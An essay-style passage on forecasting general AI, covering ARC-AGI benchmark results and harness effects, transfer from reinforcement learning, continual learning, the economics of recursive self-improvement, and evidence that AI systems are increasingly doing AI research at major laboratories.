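*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. A patient wouldn't mind if her doctor had needed a million textbooks to become good. Efficiency still matters to a forecaster, because a system that learns inefficiently will struggle with tasks for which nobody has collected that much material.

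Chollet also assumes, for simplicity, that the system starts each task with a blank state. A system could therefore do very well on his measure even if it forgot every skill as soon as it had learned it. He notes that the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning.

### Three versions of ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is Chollet's attempt at a practical test. Its puzzles contain no language and require only knowledge that people have from infancy or soon after, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

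| Version | What the solver sees | What the solver must do | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of coloured grids | Find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid | About 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same | The same, but with rules that have several steps or use symbols | About 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A simple game on a 64 × 64 grid, with no instructions | Explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win each level in few actions | Usually a few minutes |

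The first version remained difficult for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, dates the rapid progress to 2024. That year a competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, also did much better than earlier models.

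*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. This counts against the strong scaling hypothesis, because years of larger pretraining runs didn't produce a model that could solve half-minute puzzles without added reasoning.

The foundation also suspects that later high scores on the first two versions came partly from practice. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on the correct ones, after which the official puzzles are no longer very unfamiliar.

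ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder. Its private games differ from the public ones, and the designers checked new games against old ones by asking whether a single program could solve both while being much shorter than two separate programs. The scoring also penalises trial and error. For each level a player completes, the score is

(human actions / player's actions)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level, and later levels count for more. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1 per cent.

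The penalty is justified because finishing a level is weak evidence that a system has understood the game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no training that kept a map of the states it had visited and tried the actions it hadn't tested yet. The program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in a preview of the test, well ahead of the best language models at the time.

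The best model at the launch in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose score was 0.50 per cent after a rescoring in April. The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but it included a game if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, playing the same set of games. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember.

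ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work.

In July, OpenAI had found that harness settings could greatly affect a model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3 per cent and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that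 the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games with that harness, so Astra's 62.7 per cent is a very large improvement in a few months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent score, which came from a different test.

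The higher score does show that Astra, with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, can learn almost all of these games from scratch. It scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so keeping its earlier work seems to have mattered more than thinking longer.

For a comparison with people, the 99.9 seems the fairer figure. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about the games, and people taking the test also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It is still reasonable to worry that a harness can add human intelligence. The foundation had seen this happen with Opus 4.6, when a harness that researchers built around a few games raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

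With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra's efficiency may come from its notes, where it recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own, with entries such as the turn number, the player's position and which way the player was facing. This record is quite close to the world model that LeCun says an intelligent system needs, although Astra's was partly in text.

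Action counts cover only part of Chollet's formula, though, because they leave out everything Astra learned before its first move. Outsiders can't tell how much practice at similar games its training included. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

These results show that current systems can learn some unfamiliar things quickly. A critic who says they only repeat their training has to explain how Astra wins games that its developers had never seen. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most work has neither. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

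### From mathematics to other fields

ARC scores don't show which part of a model's training produced the ability, but researchers can investigate this by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. The results matter for forecasts because reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. If skills learned on those tasks carry over to law or management, developers may not need a way to score legal or managerial work.

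Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model, on mathematics problems only. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, and another by RL with a reward for the right final answer.

| Test (per cent) | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
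| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning questions | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation damaged some of the model's other skills, while RL preserved or improved all of them. Huan and colleagues also compared over 20 existing models and found that most of those good at mathematics hadn't carried their gains to other fields, though the ones trained by RL did better. A likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already sometimes gives, so it changes the network less. The team's measurements of the model's internal activity and word choices fit this explanation.

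The size of the transfer is less clear. RL raised scores on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests in the table by an average of 148 per cent of their starting values, but the average falls to 26 per cent without the planning test. The untrained model scored 10.7 on that test, possibly because it often failed to give an answer in the required form. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the format rather than learning to plan. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on mathematics brought limited gains in other areas, though it preserved other skills better than imitation did.

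In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they were trained from, using 16 tests. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code and lost 23 in other fields, while a 14-billion-weight model from the same family gained about 25 points on both.

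Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. They trained separate copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or fields that need a lot of knowledge. The mathematics copy got better at code, but both it and the code copy got worse at questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy fields improved at mathematics but got worse even in those fields. When they repeated the mathematics training with a different model of 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

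The two papers may disagree largely because they started from different kinds of models. Huan and colleagues used a model that had only been pretrained, whereas Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow instructions and answer coherently. A model that has only been pretrained can make a one-time gain on nearly any test by learning to answer questions properly.

### What reinforcement learning adds

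Recent work supports the idea that RL often brings out abilities a model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. Since the chat training improved mathematics, the model probably had much of that ability already. RL on mathematics was less effective at improving open-ended answers, because that required a model to judge the answers and checking for a correct one wasn't enough.

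*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified patterns of activity inside the networks that seemed to account for gains on new tasks. Switching these patterns off in an RL-trained model made it do worse on selected questions about logic and physical common sense. Amplifying them in the original model, which had had no RL, improved its performance.

The same limit appears in how often models succeed. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) reports training an image-reading model with RL on problems about physical fields. The model's score rose from 28.7 to 45.4 on the kinds of problem it had practised and from 22.3 to 33.3 on kinds it hadn't, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. But the share of problems it could solve at least once in eight attempts fell, which means the model became more consistent but lost some problems it used to solve occasionally.

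Skills appear to carry over best when training is varied. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) provides the clearest case. A robot-control model that practised a single task got worse with objects it hadn't seen. When researchers trained it on many tasks, its success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with a familiar object, and by up to 39 points when the object was also new. But practising with more scenes or more objects helped mainly with new scenes or new objects, respectively.

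Games can provide variety too. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-weight model on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. On 3,100 reasoning problems from a separate collection, the original model got 56.0 per cent right, and the trained copies got 59.0 after code, 62.3 after mathematics and 63.5 after games. The lead of games over mathematics is small but probably real, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. On harder tests of contest mathematics and software repair, though, the changes were inconclusive.

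Transfer can also be negative, and it depends on which field a model trains in. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a statistically guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained in one field and used in another. This minimum was higher than the original model's in nine of twelve pairings. Training on mathematics raised the minimum for every other field, while training on database queries lowered it for mathematics by 4 points.

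These models are small, and nobody has published a controlled experiment like this at Astra's size. Still, skills fairly consistently carry over to tasks that resemble the training tasks, so more varied training helps with more tasks. AI could become broader this way, but only if developers keep supplying varied training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and predicts that progress will follow investment from one such field to the next. The paper exaggerates when it adds that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way, since a good physicist may reason badly about tax law. But she can usually learn it without anyone building her a training programme.

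### Bouchard's list of obstacles

Forecasters who base a prediction on a mechanism have to say what that mechanism still can't do. Bouchard (2025) argues in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that scaling won't solve six problems: generalisation, data efficiency, hierarchical planning, learning from video, reliability and continual learning. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that language models had made no progress on any of them and that AGI was therefore very unlikely within five to ten years.

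Readers immediately objected to the claim of "no progress". One pointed to o3's results on the first version of ARC. Another, Ben West, offered to bet that neutral judges would find a 2025 video model's output more realistic than a 2023 model's. Later evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others.

Bouchard's example of limited generalisation is DeepMind's MuZero, which can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th without more training. Astra can play new games, which is clearly progress. The published approach is to train on a wide variety of tasks and let the model reason and remember while it works. Transfer from RL is still patchy, so this isn't a complete solution, and Sutskever still thought in late 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

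**Data efficiency.** DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 971,000 recorded human games before it could learn StarCraft II properly by playing against itself. Bouchard calculates that, at ten minutes a game, this amounts to 18.5 years of continuous play. Astra learns a simple game in fewer moves than most people, but only after more training than a person could complete. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens, while even Chinchilla trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text.

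Some people reply that pretraining gives models what evolution gave us, but Chollet offers a reason to doubt this. He says evolution adds information to DNA very slowly, so people can't be born knowing much that is specific to human life. A language model starts with vastly more knowledge after pretraining. Developers have a way to make models learn quickly from that point, but no published method for reaching general ability from as little data as a child gets. They may not need one as long as data and computing power are affordable.

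**Hierarchical planning.** To make a sandwich, a person has to get bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which may mean stepping around something on the floor. Bouchard doubts that current systems can plan at all these levels together. One relevant test is Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources and prepare for dangers across nine floors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 15.8 per cent of the possible reward in its best setting, and that Astra earned 51.4 per cent in a single run. Both had help from a harness that recorded plans and landmarks and gave advice about the current floor. Without that help, Sol levelled off at about 11 per cent however long it reasoned.

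Planning has improved quickly but still fails about half the time or more in a game with known rules. LeCun's 2022 paper sketches a system that would plan at several levels of abstraction, but nobody has built it at a scale that would test the idea. The approach that works in practice is for models to write plans in text, revise them and keep them in memory. METR's horizon of at least 16 hours suggests that this is enough for some long software tasks.

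**Learning from video.** Video lacks the convenient units of text, since a single pixel means almost nothing, and the number of possible next frames is enormous. Bouchard concludes that predicting video pixel by pixel is hopeless. Meta's robot-arm model, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. This method has been published and works for simple handling of objects.

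Models that generate whole frames have also turned out better than Bouchard's argument implies. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reported that the video generator Veo 3 could solve simple mazes and pick out the edges of objects without being trained specifically for those tasks. Neither result is close to learning a trade by watching somebody do it. But general intelligence doesn't seem to require sight, so this problem may hold back robots more than AGI.

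Bouchard notes that some uses need a success rate of 99.999 per cent, and that going from 90 to 99 per cent is often very hard. In workplace data from Mertens and colleagues, the failure rate took more than two years to halve. At that pace, going from 90 to 99 per cent success would take about seven years (3.3 halvings), and going from 90 to 99.999 per cent would take more than 25 years (over 13 halvings).

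When answers are easy to check, retrying the wrong ones is a shortcut to reliability. Suppose a model fails 10 per cent of the time, its failures are independent, and a perfect checker sends back every wrong answer. After three attempts, only 0.1 per cent of tasks are still wrong. Code with good tests and formal mathematical proofs come fairly close to these conditions. Bouchard's example, a summary of financial documents, doesn't, because somebody has to read the documents to check it, and a model that misreads a footnote once may well misread it again. The shortcut isn't available for such work, although few people do it with 99.999 per cent reliability either.

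### Is a context window enough?

Continual learning is the last item and probably the most important, because a system that can't retain what it learns lacks an ability that nearly every person has. Success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that Astra can retain what it learns, because everything it learned about a game was in its context window or its notes.

Chollet's framework separates an intelligent system, which learns, from a "skill program", the frozen product of that learning. By this standard, a deployed language model is a skill program with a good working memory. But the distinction between system and program has become less clear since 2019, when a frozen program for one game couldn't learn another, because a frozen program can now learn a new game.

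Lasting learning is difficult because changing the weights to store something new tends to overwrite something old. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they taught a small model new facts by ordinary retraining, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the model learned about as much and its score fell by 11 per cent. This suggests a possible way to make learning last, but nobody has yet shown that it lets a model absorb years of varied experience, and storing facts is easier than acquiring skills.

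There is a serious case that developers won't need it:

1. Much of what an employee learns on the job is information about clients, files and procedures, which fits in text.
2. A person who reads 250 words a minute for a 40-hour week reads 600,000 words, or about 800,000 tokens. A context window of a million tokens can hold all of that.
3. Compaction and notes can stretch the window over longer periods, and models are getting better at using both.
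4. Developers release new models every few months, and can train each one on what earlier models recorded.

If this is right, an AI system could do most jobs without changing its own weights, much as a person with severe amnesia might manage with an excellent diary and a yearly operation to update her memory.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares the diary approach to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play well. No instructions would be good enough, because much of the skill can't be put into words.

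When Astra's only memory was the notes it chose to write, it lost more than a third of the available marks in games that most people can finish in minutes. Patel is right that notes leave things out. But when Astra could also keep its hidden reasoning in condensed form, it recovered nearly all of those marks without any change to its weights. The case for the context window therefore looks better than it did in 2025, at least for tasks that take hours. Over a year, a model would have to condense its memories repeatedly, and errors might accumulate.

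Whether this would count as AGI depends on the definition. Excellent notes might be enough to meet OpenAI's economic definition, but not the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which tests long-term memory separately. A direct test would be to give a model and a new employee the same job for six months, without retraining the model, and compare how much each improves between the first month and the last.

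## Could AI systems that do AI research close the gap?

Continual learning is still unsolved, but some forecasters don't think people have to solve it. They expect AI systems to become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic version of this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned as follows:

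1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

People now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and perhaps inventing it.

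Good's argument can't explain how narrow AI becomes general, because it starts with a machine that already beats people at everything. The version in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book requires only an AI that is good enough at AI research to help build a better one, and they think nobody knows how good that AI would have to be. On this view, a forecaster can admit to not knowing what today's systems lack.

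Critics such as Davies object that this only postpones the explanation. If finding the missing ability requires general intelligence, an AI would need to be general before it could discover how to become general.

The best reply is that AI research may require a narrow enough set of skills for AI systems to master it before they reach general AI. An AI researcher has to read papers, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, but doesn't have to run a hospital ward or comfort a child. A program can score many of the experimental results within hours, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically. AI companies also have detailed records of their own research to train on.

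Critics can check this argument, since it predicts that AI will match AI researchers before it matches people at most other work. But it is only a partial explanation, because a system could be excellent at routine research and poor at the kind needed to find the missing ability.

### When does the loop speed up?

Economists study the loop by asking how much progress each increase in research effort produces. They measure software efficiency by how little computation developers need to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

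Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when a laboratory doubles the total research it has ever done. To double efficiency once, the laboratory must multiply that total by

2^(1/r)

which is about 1.41 if r is 2, and 4 if r is 0.5.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency gives the laboratory twice as many AI researchers, because each one needs half as much computation. The table starts with 100 units of past research and assumes the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

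| Doubling | AI researchers, relative to the start | New research needed if r = 2 | Time | New research needed if r = 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 41 units | 12 months | 300 units | 12 months |
| Second | 2 | 59 units | 8.5 months | 1,200 units | 24 months |
| Third | 4 | 83 units | 6 months | 4,800 units | 48 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When r is 2, the second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the first, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes less time. When r is 0.5, the work quadruples while the number of researchers only doubles. Progress continues, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes a year.

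Taken literally, the fast case fits infinitely many doublings into about 41 months. In reality, r would fall or the laboratory would run out of some resource, so the model is more useful for showing whether progress is accelerating at a given time than for predicting where progress will end up.

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI does all the research. In their model, the loop sustains itself if

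(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the first term at about 1 because they estimate efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the last term at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

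To estimate the loop's actual strength, they started from a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, which puts the loop's strength at roughly 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold rise in research effort.

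Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. But they also think the return per point is rising, which an average over 16 points hides. The other inputs are uncertain too. One estimate they cite, which covers the whole process of making a model, has efficiency growing tenfold a year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be above it. So their finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

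### Computing power and the slowest step

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a laboratory doubles its AI researchers but not its chips, each researcher can run half as many experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how much that would make up for running fewer. One attempt to measure this from past spending was inconclusive.

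Some algorithmic improvements also help much more in large models than in small ones, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips might discover better algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. But this pattern may exist because researchers expected to have more chips and looked for improvements that work at large scale. They would then find different improvements if they didn't expect more chips.

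Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI makes the second a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the overall efficiency of training less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial automation to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the other process.

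The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

A company can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips and data. This slower feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even when r is below 1 for software alone. But it depends on factories, power stations and customers, so it is unlikely to produce an explosion within months.

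### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim because rapid growth often levels off, and that its defenders haven't provided the evidence it needs, though he doesn't say it is impossible. A famous model from 1960, for instance, predicted that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026.

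One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more money and people into the research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, not from who works on them.

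He is probably right that ideas will get harder to find, but the case with r = 2 shows that this alone doesn't stop the loop. His chip example even supports the opposite conclusion. If chips kept doubling every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5. If chips had been doing the research, and research effort had grown in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. AI software may have a much lower r, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at about 1.

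Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computation has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Epoch's index shows the same pattern. But if each point on the index raises research output by the same percentage, linear growth in the score still means exponential growth in research output. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how large that percentage is.

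The philosopher David Chalmers defended lasting growth by claiming that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, whose relatively small advantage over an average person enabled him to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, provides little evidence about later rounds. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines.

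Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. This is a good argument against growth through many orders of magnitude, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into a year. Reaching AGI might take only a few doublings, or one good idea. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore much stronger against runaway superintelligence than against the idea that AI systems doing research could help turn narrow systems into general ones.

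### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close human direction.

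IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned levels for Claude's share of the work, so the levels came from Anthropic's own model. The resulting index also doesn't measure the speed of research.

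Epoch's index provides a rough outside check on speed. The best score rose by about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the pace increased but didn't double. However, most of the increase in Claude's share came in the last six months of the second period, so its effects may not show up yet.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers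 the agents could replace.

More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its figures on code and experiments, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has stronger evidence about well-specified tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

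In another experiment, AI agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

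Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had turned out preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher did badly. The improvement between models is more informative, though it still relies on Claude as the judge.

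The claim that Claude makes staff four times as productive comes from a poll of 130 people, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, notes that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

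### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that had no automatic score. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

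The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty set-ups on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also much like the authors' own.

The agents did worse at following up those hypotheses. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to find a way to detect when a model is being used on data unlike the kind it is suited to. It gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after weak tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol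 ran into similar problems.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. A more important limitation is that the study didn't test the newest models, such as Astra, which might do better.

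### Could they find a new paradigm?

An AI system's success at well-specified tasks is only weak evidence that it could find a new paradigm, a fundamentally different approach to building intelligent systems. In such tasks, somebody has already decided what counts as better. A new paradigm may do worse than the old one at first, and researchers may have to change their tests to see its advantages.

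Anthropic answers that AI progress rarely depends on such ideas. It says that major ones, such as the Transformer (the network design behind current language models), arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, but it concedes that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce that kind of judgement. Its first point also helps only if small steps can lead to AGI, and people who think a new idea is necessary deny that they can.

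Faster routine research could still help to find a rare idea. Suppose that one idea in a thousand would work. A laboratory that tests 50 ideas a year has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a good one in that time, and a laboratory that tests 500 has about a 39 per cent chance. This assumes that the laboratory recognises a good idea when it tests one. If AI agents wrongly reject nine out of ten good ideas, the chance with 500 tests falls back to about 5 per cent. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were better at proposing ideas than at testing them properly, so their mistakes could cancel much of the benefit of speed.

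AI research could also accelerate without making AI much more general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think an acceleration limited to the narrow abilities, which are all the loop needs, is more likely in the near term. But they also describe how it might spread to broader abilities. A system trying to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very little data and update their weights after deployment, which would be a large step towards continual learning.

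AI systems could find such a method by trial and error only if they had a quick way to tell whether it works. A six-month comparison with a new employee is far too slow for a process that needs thousands of trials. If somebody found a one-hour test that reliably predicted the six-month result, lasting learning would become much more like the research problems on which AI systems already do well.

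## Will general capability arrive in a jump or build up piece by piece?

Suppose a laboratory finds a way for AI systems to retain what they learn. General AI might follow within weeks, or the method might work badly at first and improve over many years. People who expect the sudden version often also expect the new system to quickly make itself far more intelligent than any person, and they tend to argue for both at once.

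Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separates two claims in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The first is that AI systems stay narrow for years and don't change the world much, then within perhaps a day or a month somebody has one system that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. He calls this scenario "brain in a box". The second, separate claim is that this system then rapidly surpasses people. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) calls the first claim "sudden emergence" and the second "explosive aftermath".

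Sudden emergence and a feedback loop in AI research can each happen without the other. A laboratory could unexpectedly build a human-level system that then improves slowly because each improvement needs more chips. Or AI could broaden gradually over a decade, and the feedback loop could take off halfway through, before any system was general. Only sudden emergence is a claim about how narrow AI becomes general.

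Garfinkel's main alternative to a jump is a smooth expansion, in which AI systems do more tasks each year and individual systems also become more general. By the time a single system could do everything a person can, it would already be much better than people at most of those things, and many other powerful systems would exist. He thinks the most likely outcome may be a messy mixture that is hard to describe. A gradual arrival would at least give people a chance to see small failures before large ones.

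AI capability can build up gradually and still increase quickly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is too steep to ski. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

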